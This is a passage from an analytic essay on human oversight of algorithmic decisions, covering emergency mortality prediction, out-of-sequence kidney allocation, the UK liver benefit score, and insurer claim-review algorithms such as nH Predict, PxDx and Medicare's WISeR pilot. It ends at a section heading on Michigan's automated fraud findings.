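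For *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 emergency doctors, nurses and managers in Sweden in 2020 and 2021 about a model that predicts death within 30 days, which none of them had used yet. Some feared that a high score would become a "death sentence", with staff giving up on patients they might have saved. Others hoped it would spare dying patients pointless tests and get them comfort and a place to stay sooner. The same prediction could therefore lead to more care or less, and the staff thought someone who could see, hear and touch the patient should decide.

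Some also expected the algorithm to make them more empathetic. They said that emergency staff focus so much on test results and saving lives that they overlook a patient's pain and fear, and that a warning that the patient was probably dying might make them stop and ask what the patient wanted. The usual argument for oversight is the reverse, that the person supplies the empathy the machine lacks.

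For *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation*, Elgin and Elgin (2024) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses, administrators and ethicists in Turkey. A critical-care nurse stressed human empathy and an understanding of context. Several participants had developed their own checks to protect underserved patients. One primary-care doctor compared the system's selections with other data, and the critical-care nurse described adjusting how her team used AI so that the most vulnerable patients came first.

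These clinicians, like the Allegheny screeners who took biased reporting into account, improve decisions only if they are right about which people the algorithm misjudges. Their careful habits may be unusual, because Elgin and Elgin recruited people from institutions known for adopting AI early and did not require experience of using it to allocate resources.

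## Ranked waiting lists for organ transplants, and the people who depart from them

About 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. Each kidney can go to only one of them and deteriorates by the hour, so national policy ranks the candidates. People depart from the ranking in two ways. A transplant centre may decline an organ on behalf of its patient, which the rules allow, and the staff who place organs sometimes skip patients. Regulators say that skipping generally breaks the rules, yet by 2024 more than a fifth of transplants of deceased donors' kidneys involved it.

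The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the allocation policies, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. When a donor dies, one of 55 regional procurement organisations recovers the organs and finds recipients. A computer ranks the eligible candidates by priority in a list called the match run. For kidneys, the order depends mainly on waiting time (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*). Children, patients near the donor and patients whose antibodies rule out many donors get some extra priority.

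The procurement organisation contacts the first candidate's transplant centre, which accepts or declines the kidney for that patient. If it declines, the offer moves to the next candidate. A doctor can override the ranking for her own patient, but she doesn't choose who gets the kidney instead.

### When a centre declines for its patient

Transplant centres often decline kidneys that other patients later receive. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* reports that a quarter of transplanted kidneys had first been offered to at least 73 candidates. Some centres receive up to 700 offers a month.

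A centre may be right to decline a kidney, for example because the patient has an infection that week or because a laboratory test shows that their immune system would attack it. But many refusals are poor evidence that a kidney is bad. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which how far down the list a kidney was accepted did not reflect how well the recipient did. They also doubt some of the reasons centres record for refusing, because centres often blamed the donor's history or the organ's condition when the same donor's other kidney had already gone to a recipient in the normal way.

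When a kidney is refused, one patient loses a chance at a transplant and someone further down the list may gain it. Refusals reduce the total number of transplants only if they take so long that nobody will accept the organ, which is a real danger. In 2023, a record 27.9% of kidneys recovered for transplant went unused.

When a transplant centre declines an organ offered to a patient, the patient has to wait for another offer and may die first. Suppose a kidney available today would give a patient 12 more years of life, and a better one available in two years would give 13 years from the time of transplant. If a quarter of such patients die while waiting, after one year on average, then declining today's kidney gives an expected 0.75 × (2 + 13) + 0.25 × 1 = 11.5 years, half a year less than accepting it. The patient also spends the extra wait on dialysis.

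A transplant centre may see this choice differently, because regulators judge centres partly by how their transplant recipients fare. The American Society of Nephrology argues that success rates are now so high that a small, clinically unimportant change in a centre's rate can affect its standing with the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). Some centres therefore decline kidneys that might serve an individual patient well. In the example, a failed transplant would count against the centre's transplant results, but the deaths of the quarter of patients who die waiting would not. The doctor's discretion is valuable because she knows her patient, but she may be using it partly to protect her centre.

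### How skipping the list became common

Out-of-sequence allocation gives discretion to two people. An employee of the procurement organisation stops following the match run and offers the kidney to a centre that seems likely to take it. A doctor at that centre can then give it to any suitable patient there, whatever the patient's priority. The centres that were skipped may never learn that a kidney was available.

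The usual justification for departing from the ranked list is that following it takes too long. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* describes the practice as a faster way to place kidneys that centres have not accepted in time, intended to prevent waste. Procurement organisations once reserved it for exceptional circumstances, but their use of it grew from 328 kidneys in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants, according to Yu and colleagues.

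Staff also began skipping candidates much nearer the top of the list. The median position at which they abandoned the order went from 466th in 2020 to 29th in 2024. A kidney is clearly at risk once centres have turned it down for hundreds of candidates, but that is much harder to say after 28, particularly since a quarter of all transplanted kidneys go through at least 73 offers.

Staff also skipped people on the waiting lists for other organs. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), found that they did so in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, including liver, lung and heart transplants. In one case, they passed over a man and gave a kidney to another man who was 3,557 places below him.

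Yu and colleagues suggest two causes for departures from the ranked list. In 2021, a new policy replaced regional boundaries with circles of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital, which brought more centres into each match run and made placement more complicated. Federal performance measures also pressure procurement organisations to get the organs they recover transplanted. An organisation gets the same credit for a transplant whether the kidney goes to the first candidate or the 500th.

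### Who received the kidneys

A donor's two kidneys are usually similar in quality, so researchers can compare outcomes when one goes to a patient in the normal order and the other goes out of sequence. Yu and colleagues found 4,313 such donors between 2020 and 2024.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
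| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| With private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| With a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Transplanted before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

The share of Hispanic recipients was about the same in both groups. The study did not compare incomes, but the differences in insurance and education suggest that skipping favoured better-off patients.

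Some of this racial difference would arise however staff chose whom to favour. The list ranks kidney patients mainly by waiting time, so people further down will usually have spent less time on dialysis. If Black patients have typically waited longer, choosing people further down will also reduce their share. The table therefore does not show that anyone preferred white patients. But the patients at the top had the stronger claim under the policy, and regularly passing them over can produce an unwarranted disparity even if the staff are not prejudiced.

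The choice of centre is harder to explain. In 2024, only about 15% of these second kidneys went to the centre that had just accepted the first, though it was an obvious choice if staff feared that nobody would want the second. Over the whole period, kidneys that went to a different centre travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same one, and were more likely to be among the best fifth by the standard measure of quality (12.2% compared with 6.8%).

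Some of these choices may have good reasons. For example, a centre that has accepted one doubtful kidney may not want to take the same risk twice. But when staff can choose a centre without explaining why, a patient's chances may depend on whom the centre's doctors know. HRSA (2025) mentions that members of OPTN's compliance committee discussed their concern that a procurement organisation was sending many out-of-sequence organs to a local centre with business ties to its chief executive. This concern about one organisation doesn't show that favouritism is common.

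### Whether skipping saves organs

Discretion can sometimes save an organ. For example, a surgeon may discover after a kidney arrives that the intended recipient has a fever. The kidney might not last long enough to go back through the national list, so federal rules let the centre use it for another suitable patient. The fever is a broken-leg cue, a decisive fact that the ranking could not include because it was made the day before.

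Yu and colleagues' paired comparison suggests that much of the skipping was not of this kind. The kidneys placed in order went to recipients at a median position of ninth on the list, so a centre near the top was often willing to take an organ from the same donor. Skipping did not make transplants faster either, as the out-of-sequence kidneys spent a median of 24.1 hours without a blood supply, compared with 19.4 hours for the others. Patient and kidney survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

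However, a donor's two kidneys are not always equally easy to place. One may have an injury or unusual anatomy that the national data do not record. Right kidneys have a shorter vein, which can make the operation harder, and they made up 58% of the kidneys placed out of sequence. Some staff were probably reacting to this difference, but it does not explain the 42% that were left kidneys.

The study also includes only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many would have gone unused if staff had kept to the list.

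OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* page reports that the share of organs going unused nationally rose as skipping increased. This is only weak evidence against the claim that skipping greatly reduced waste. Both could have risen because procurement organisations were recovering more kidneys of doubtful quality, in which case the waste might have been worse without skipping.

But skipping has declined since 2025, according to early data that OPTN (2026) discussed in April. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the discard rate for kidneys fell by 7.2% in 2025, its first improvement since at least 2020. If skipping had been saving large numbers of kidneys, the discard rate would probably have risen when staff did less of it.

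Two other changes could explain the fall. The Collaborative thinks procurement organisations became more cautious after public scandals about organ recovery, and they may have recovered fewer kidneys that were hard to place. In October 2024, OPTN also changed its measure of kidney quality to stop marking down kidneys from Black donors or donors with hepatitis C. A better official score might have persuaded centres to accept some of these kidneys. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) studies the effects of this change.

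Skipping patients on the list may save some organs, but there is little evidence that it saved enough to justify its use in more than a fifth of kidney transplants. Each mistaken use harms patients who have waited years.

### What federal regulators did

Procurement organisations had relied on a federal provision that allows departures from the list to avoid wasting organs. In a directive of 21 February 2025, HRSA said that the provision applies to transplant centres and gives procurement organisations no authority to skip anyone. A centre may use it only when a particular organ would otherwise go to waste, not to reduce waste in general, and must explain the circumstances.

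HRSA also told OPTN to prohibit offers to a centre as a whole, because the law requires each offer to be for a named patient. It objected to offers by phone call and text message, which leave no record in the national system. The codes for explaining why a patient did not get an organ were also a problem because OPTN had updated them only twice in 25 years. Staff could choose "other, specify" and write in their own reason, and HRSA wanted OPTN to audit those entries and refer suspicious patterns for investigation.

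The government launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocation in August 2025. By January 2026, HRSA had produced compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026). It had also made OPTN pause related work on a new method of ranking candidates until OPTN fixed the problem. The dashboard and reports track totals, so they could help regulators spot a procurement organisation that repeatedly favours one centre.

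Regulators also wanted a lawful fast route for kidneys that are truly hard to place, but it is difficult to decide which kidneys qualify. Under one 2025 proposal, a kidney would count as hard to place if it had spent more than six hours without a blood supply when a centre accepted it. OPTN (2025) records its data committee's objection that the system could not reliably establish how long a kidney had been without blood when staff first offered it out of sequence, so nobody could audit the rule. A time limit also creates an incentive to delay, since staff could make a good kidney eligible just by being slow.

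A more promising idea came before the board in January 2026. Once a kidney entered the fast route, several centres would consider it at the same time, but it would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepted it (OPTN, 2026). If ten centres each need an hour to decide, asking them all at once would take one hour instead of ten. This would save much of the time that skipping patients is supposed to save, without passing over anyone whose centre wants the kidney. The fast route was still in development in April.

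Staff at procurement organisations still have a strong reason to place difficult organs quickly, because a different federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, decides which organisations keep their territories based on performance. Its final rule of 3 November 2026 retains this system and should open 35 service areas to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). The agency also dropped its proposed definition of a "medically complex organ" because experts did not agree on one.

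### A national formula for livers in the United Kingdom

Until 2018, a donated liver in the United Kingdom generally went to a transplant centre, where doctors chose which of their patients received it. In March 2018, the country addressed this discretion by starting to allocate livers from brain-dead donors through a national list of patients ranked by the Transplant Benefit Score.

Most countries rank liver patients by urgency, meaning how soon they are likely to die without a transplant. The British score is an attempt to measure expected benefit instead. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, and is in essence a subtraction:

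benefit = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant.

Because the donor's characteristics affect the first prediction, a patient can rank high for one liver and lower for another. A very sick patient who would probably die even with a transplant gets a low score, as does a patient who can safely wait.

The formula counts survival only over the next five years, which puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 60-year-old man would live one year on average without a transplant and four of the next five years with one. His benefit is three years. A 25-year-old woman would live two and a half years without a transplant and four and a half of the next five with one, so her benefit is two years and he ranks above her. But if the transplant would let him live for 12 years in all and her for 35, he would gain 11 years over a lifetime and she would gain 32.5,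 nearly all of which the formula ignores. Her youth also lowers her rank because it helps her survive on the waiting list.

One argument for a short window is that predictions become less reliable further into the future. There is also a moral argument against using lifetime gains, because doing so would push older patients down the list. But choosing a window means deciding whose years count, and more accurate five-year predictions would not remove the effect of that choice.

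Some patients with liver cancer can lose out for a different reason. If a model relies heavily on signs of liver failure, it may predict that a patient with a dangerous tumour in an otherwise working liver can wait, although the tumour could grow until a transplant is no longer possible. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single model that measures benefit on the same scale for patients with and without the most common liver cancer. The problem depends on the system's design, and the same paper argues that under existing rules based on waiting time and tumour criteria, cancer patients still wait less and die less often than others.

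The evidence that the British score prevents deaths is limited because it comes from a simulation. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life when compared with ranking by need, ranking by results after transplant, and the old system of allocation to centres. Researchers ran the simulation to choose a policy, and it did not measure how many patients died before and after March 2018. A simple count of those deaths would not show whether the score prevents them either, since the pandemic disrupted transplantation two years later, and the number and quality of donated livers change from year to year.

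A review of the score would also need to compare deaths by age and diagnosis, because total deaths could fall while deaths among young adults or cancer patients rose.

The United Kingdom judges its liver scheme mainly by how long patients survive after joining the list, including those who never get a transplant, and this measure deserves more attention in the American debate. An American centre that declines a usable organ can protect its transplant results while its patient dies waiting. If regulators measured survival from registration, the centre's results would include that death. British centres also do not compete with one another for money, so a national list threatens them less.

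### Whether patients are owed an explanation

Suppose a complex model could rank patients more accurately than any formula, but nobody could say why it ranked one above another. The philosopher Alex John London thinks accuracy should matter more than explanation in medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how the drugs worked, because they had good evidence that the drugs were effective. On this view, it would be inconsistent to require an explanation for an algorithm's rankings, and harmful if that requirement made its predictions worse.

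*"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) replies that allocation is different. It accepts that accuracy matters, because better predictions help scarce organs benefit patients more. But it argues that a fair procedure must also give reasons, so that people can check for bias and hold someone accountable. Patients deserve these reasons because the decision affects their health and must not be arbitrary, even if the explanation teaches no one more about medicine.

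The lithium comparison seems incomplete. A patient who takes lithium wants to know whether it will help, but one who is refused a liver so that someone else can have it may also want to know why the other person's claim was stronger, which the model's accuracy doesn't explain.

London's argument still has force, because requiring explanations could lead to more deaths. If an opaque model would save 100 people and a transparent one 95, the other five also have a claim, even though nobody can name them. Rueda and colleagues point out that some medical systems have been both accurate and explainable. Where the two conflict, patients probably have a stronger claim to know what the ranking is meant to achieve than to know every step of the calculation. The 25-year-old woman could object to the five-year window without following the statistics, as long as someone told her it existed. An agency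 could tell her that even if the model were opaque.

Patients can find staff decisions harder to question than a formula. The American match run follows a published policy, but a patient whom staff skip may never learn that a kidney was available. By 2024, "other" was the reason centres gave most often for declining kidneys before staff began to skip the list. HRSA's directive asked OPTN to record how many organs centres had refused on each patient's behalf and how many of those cases involved skipping, and to publish totals for each centre and procurement organisation. With those figures, a patient could ask her doctor why the centre keeps declining kidneys for her, or move to a centre that accepts more of them.

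## Health insurers' algorithms and the clinicians who sign the denials

A health insurer keeps the money when it refuses to pay for treatment. That gives it a more direct interest in refusing than a transplant centre has when it declines a usable kidney, perhaps to protect its statistics. Some American insurers use algorithms when they judge claims, but tell critics that the algorithm does not decide who gets covered. Much of the evidence on the two best-known systems comes from lawsuits and press reports, and neither of the courts involved has yet ruled on whether clinicians actually examined the cases. More figures are available for a newer government programme, which pays the companies that employ its reviewers for refusals.

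### Where an algorithm enters a coverage decision

Prior authorisation means that a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before giving a treatment, or risk not being paid. It is rare in traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. But in Medicare Advantage, the alternative run by private insurers, 99% of members are in plans that require it for some services, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. The law firm also cites a survey in which 84% of insurers reported using AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorisation and fraud detection.

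Post-acute care is the care a patient needs after leaving hospital, such as several weeks in a nursing home after a broken hip. The insurer decides whether to pay for it and when to stop paying.

Insurers can use algorithms before treatment to compare a request with the coverage rules, during treatment to predict how many more days of care a patient needs, and after treatment to check the bill.

An insurer can approve one more claim without refusing another, so a reviewer doesn't have to choose between patients as she would when allocating kidneys or home visits. Rules on human review often cover only refusals, and the algorithm may approve claims by itself. The reviewer can then overturn wrongful refusals, but she never sees wrongful approvals. If she signs every refusal without reading the file, the outcomes are the same as if the algorithm had decided alone.

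### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's best-known Medicare Advantage plans. In 2023, the families of two members who had died sued the company. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) summarises the case, they allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the program to deny care in violation of members' insurance agreements.

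UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said the tool only helps staff tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's quotes the spokesperson as saying that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

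A prediction that is officially only a guide can still decide cases if managers judge staff by how closely they follow it. The health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers judged staff this way. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT cited internal documents that set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

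If that goal applied to each patient, it left almost no discretion, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If it applied to an employee's average, she had a little more. With 50 patients projected to stay 20 days each, she could add ten days in total. She could give all ten to one frail patient, but to add any more she would have to shorten someone else's stay. The target would then impose a limit on total days that the insurance policy does not. The goal is known from a press account of company documents, and UnitedHealth may dispute what it meant in practice.

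A Senate subcommittee investigated Medicare Advantage insurers and published its report in October 2024. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes the subcommittee's charge that insurers were "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". According to a summary by the insurance broker NFP, the report found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in post-acute care denials at the largest insurers.

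This is the conclusion of an official investigation, so it is stronger evidence than an allegation in a lawsuit. But we can't tell from a rise in refusals how many of the refused patients needed the care. Insurers may also have tightened their policies when they adopted the software, in which case clinicians would have refused more people even without it.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Records of how often staff departed from the projected length of stay, and what happened to those who did, would be particularly useful.

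The case is still far from a verdict. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), which also covers expert evidence, reset the deadlines for class certification, when a judge decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. By August the sides were arguing about damages. The plaintiffs want back part of what members paid for their insurance, and UnitedHealth wants to argue that courts cannot revise rates filed with a regulator. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the company raised this defence too late.

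### PxDx and the batch signature

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software checks whether a billed procedure matches a diagnosis for which Cigna covers it, and batches claims for a doctor's signature. A class action filed in July 2023 alleges that Cigna used it to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual review that California law requires. If that is true, the doctors' review of those claims was nominal.

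Cigna called the suit baseless. It said that "only a small subset of services" goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

Signing denials in batches is not always careless. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who opens the file will usually reach the same answer as the software. She can change the outcome only when the file reveals an error in the bill, such as a missing diagnosis or a mistyped code. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rejected claims contain such an error. Reading all 1,000 files for five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or 100 minutes for each claim corrected. An insurer might consider that poor value for a cheap test, but without that review, the 50 patients would be left with bills their insurance should have paid.

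The court has not settled whether Cigna's doctors read the claims. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the suit proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The same judge later rejected some of the legal claims because they came too late, and agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

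These rulings reveal a practical problem with using lawsuits to enforce human review. To challenge a review as nominal, a patient must first show that the software handled her claim, and the insurer holds the records that would prove it.

### What a reversal on appeal measures

Mondaq reports that the plaintiffs in one suit over a Medicare Advantage insurer's tool claimed that more than 90% of denials were overturned on appeal, and offered this as proof of a high error rate. If the figure is right, many of the denials that patients contest are flawed, but it provides little evidence about the denials they don't contest.

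An invented example with two insurers shows why. Each issues 1,000 denials and receives 100 appeals. Assume that every appeal reaches the right answer.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 150 | 700 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 90 | 90 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 10 | 10 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all denials that are wrong | 15% | 70% |
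| Patients wrongly denied who never appeal | 60 | 610 |

Both insurers have a reversal rate of 90%, though B is wrong more than four times as often. Most patients with a good case appeal at A, but most at B do not, perhaps because they are too ill or do not know they can. An outsider looking at the appeals alone could conclude only that between 90 and 990 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. This is the selective labels problem again, because denials are re-examined only when patients appeal.

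Appeal decisions can also be wrong. Even when a reversal is correct, the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on the file she had, for example if the doctor sent a missing scan with the appeal.

A regulator could get a much better estimate of how many denials are wrong by having independent clinicians re-read a random sample of the ones nobody appealed. If they judged 20% of the sample wrong, about 180 of the 900 unappealed denials would be wrong. Adding the 90 denials reversed on appeal gives 270, or 27% of all 1,000 denials.

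Delays also limit what an appeal can fix. If an insurer stops paying for a nursing home, the patient may have to go home or pay for the care herself while she appeals. If she wins a month later, she can get back any money she spent, but if she went home, she can't get back the rehabilitation she missed.

### A Medicare pilot that pays for refusals

In January 2026 the federal government brought this kind of review to traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The model is due to run through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The government chose them because it considers them prone to fraud or waste. It has some reason to, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had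 risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

Six technology companies, one for each state, review doctors' requests for advance approval. A doctor who doesn't ask in advance can still treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

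Doctors cannot formally appeal a refused request until they have performed the service and submitted a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). They have to risk not being paid to get a second review, and patients who never get a refused injection do not appear in the appeal statistics.

The company earns a share of what Medicare would have spent on the refused service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the share at up to 20%. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which opposes the programme, puts it at 25%. The newsletter also quotes the agency's actuary warning that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

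CMS has tried to weaken that incentive. It audits decisions and withholds or takes back a company's payment if the doctor gets the refusal overturned. It also pays only once per patient for each service, so the company bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS can withhold payments for poor performance or remove the company from the programme.

But taking back the payment only works when somebody fights the refusal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses ten requests for a $2,000 service and earns 20% of the savings. If doctors overturn six, the company keeps four payments of $400, or $1,600. The penalty for low quality scores is only 5% to 10%, according to the records EFF obtained, so the company would still keep at least $1,440 before the cost of the reviews, compared with nothing if it had approved all ten.

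This means that a clinician's employer can profit from her wrongful denials but not from her wrongful approvals, which was not true of the Allegheny screeners or the Colorado teams. It does not prove that any clinician refused a patient for money. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead paid for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Medicare has tried contingency fees before, and DLA Piper says that auditors paid this way issued so many denials that they caused a large backlog of appeals.

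### Refusals, delays and missing procedures

Approval rates have differed widely between states.

| State and company | Share approved | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, Virtix Health | 47% | To 30 March 2026 |
| Texas, Cohere Health | 62% at the first attempt | Early months of 2026 |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | About 80% | Reported in August 2026 |

The Washington figure comes from *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The Texas figure comes from the same newsletter's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, which attributes it to federal and company officials. Innovaccer gave its own figure in *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a presentation to Ohio doctors.

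EFF's comparison of the Texas rate with approvals of about 92% in Medicare Advantage is unfair to WISeR. The government picked WISeR's services because it suspected that many were unnecessary, so it would expect a lower approval rate even from perfect reviewers. The gap between Washington and Ohio is harder to dismiss. Some of it may come from differences in the requests, in local coverage rules or in how the companies count, and Ohio's figure is from later in the year. Still, the same requirement for a clinician to review refusals did not produce similar results in the two states.

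Cohere says that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". That may be accurate, and it is a sensible division of work, but the software still determines which patients' requests a person must review. A clinician who sees only the requests that the software did not approve may come to expect something wrong with each of them, which would make automation bias more likely.

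The Ohio figures allow a rough estimate of the clinicians' workload. Innovaccer reported 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed 22% for reasons such as an ineligible provider and was waiting for medical records on 15%. If the 80% approval rate refers to the remaining 28,000 or so, about 5,700 were refused, or roughly 80 each working day. At 20 minutes per file, three or four full-time clinicians could read them all. Real review therefore looks affordable at this scale, and CMS could easily publish how long clinicians spend on each refusal.

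Delays were the more obvious failure in the first months. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but EFF found in the agency's records that one request waited 83 days. Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes WISeR, reports in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* that answers took 15 to 20 days on average at the University of Washington's hospitals. In her state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight.

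One patient in the report is Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused him a steroid injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. His wife said afterwards that there "has to be a human touch in any authorization", although the programme's rules already required a clinician to review the refusal.

Some of the trouble had causes other than algorithms. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces some delays in Ohio to an unfinished website and some missed payments in Arizona to a billing mismatch. Innovaccer had told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

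The best evidence on WISeR's overall effect is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after. Relative to the other states, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the remaining WISeR services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

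Neprash says they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed. If every procedure had happened a month later than usual, the first six months would have contained only five months' worth of procedures, a 17% fall with no refusals. Delays were not that uniform, but the estimate for the second six months should be more informative than the first. Even a lasting fall would include both refusals and requests that doctors never made because of the paperwork. Human review of refusals cannot help patients whose doctors never made a request.

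### The records suit

Much of this information is public because EFF sued for it. Its January request under the Freedom of Information Act went unanswered, and in March it filed its *Complaint* (2026) in a federal court in California. EFF asked for the contracts, any audits, and any tests of the companies' software for accuracy or bias, but did not try to stop the programme.

CMS has released about 1,800 pages of records so far, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces over 800 of them. These include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. Hanson describes one letter in which CMS told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and another in which it questioned Virtix's "denial patterns". Arizona's contractor, Zyter, replied that its faults were technical and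 had not affected clinical review.

The letters are a good example of monitoring totals, because the agency noticed a pattern of denials across Washington within three months. But as Hanson points out, they do not establish that patients lost care they needed. In September, EFF still considered important questions about the companies' AI systems unanswered.

Appeal figures would also help, despite their limits. In a June letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for each state's appeal rate and its numbers of approvals, refusals and dismissals. The pilot's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but government funding expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to end the pilot.

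### Rules written for insurers

Under a 2024 federal rule, AI should not be the only basis for denying coverage, according to an article by Crowell & Moring. Several states have also passed their own laws, according to a version of the article on the legal site Mondaq.

| State | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | Individual assessments led by clinicians |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | Clinicians review each prior-authorisation denial individually, and medical directors use independent judgement |
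| Maryland (HB 820) and Nebraska (LB 77) | No denial, delay or change of care based solely on an algorithm |
| Indiana (HB 1271, March 2026) | No automated cut in the billing level on grounds of medical necessity unless a person reviews the medical record |

The word "solely" makes the Maryland and Nebraska laws easy to satisfy on paper, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature is a second basis for the decision. Arizona's law addresses nominal review more directly: medical directors "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which would also cover a colleague's recommendation. But to enforce it, an inspector has to find out what a doctor did before signing, and the signature doesn't show whether she read the file. Indiana's law refers to the medical record, which makes compliance easier to check because a computer system can log whether someone opened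 the record.

Researchers could test whether these laws changed decisions by comparing refusal rates in Arizona and in states without such a law, before and after Arizona's law took effect, much as Neprash and Barnett did for WISeR. A clear fall in refusals would suggest that doctors had been signing some they would not have defended. If the rates did not change, doctors might have been careful all along or might still be signing without reading. Independent reviewers could distinguish between these explanations by rereading a random sample of refusals.

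The cases above give some reason to doubt that a duty to review is enough. WISeR required review from its first day, yet one contractor still refused more requests than it approved. The Cigna suit, which began before California passed SB 1120, already relied on a state requirement to examine claims individually. In the three years since the suit began, the parties have spent much of their time arguing over who is entitled to ask whether Cigna met that requirement.

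## Automated welfare decisions with and without an official's check

An insurer's denial usually carries a clinician's signature, even if nobody read the file. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer program declare, without anyone's signature, that people had committed fraud, fine them and take the money from their wages. Other cases went to investigators. The state later re-examined both kinds of case, allowing a rare comparison of fraud findings made with and without human involvement.

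### Michigan's fraud findings

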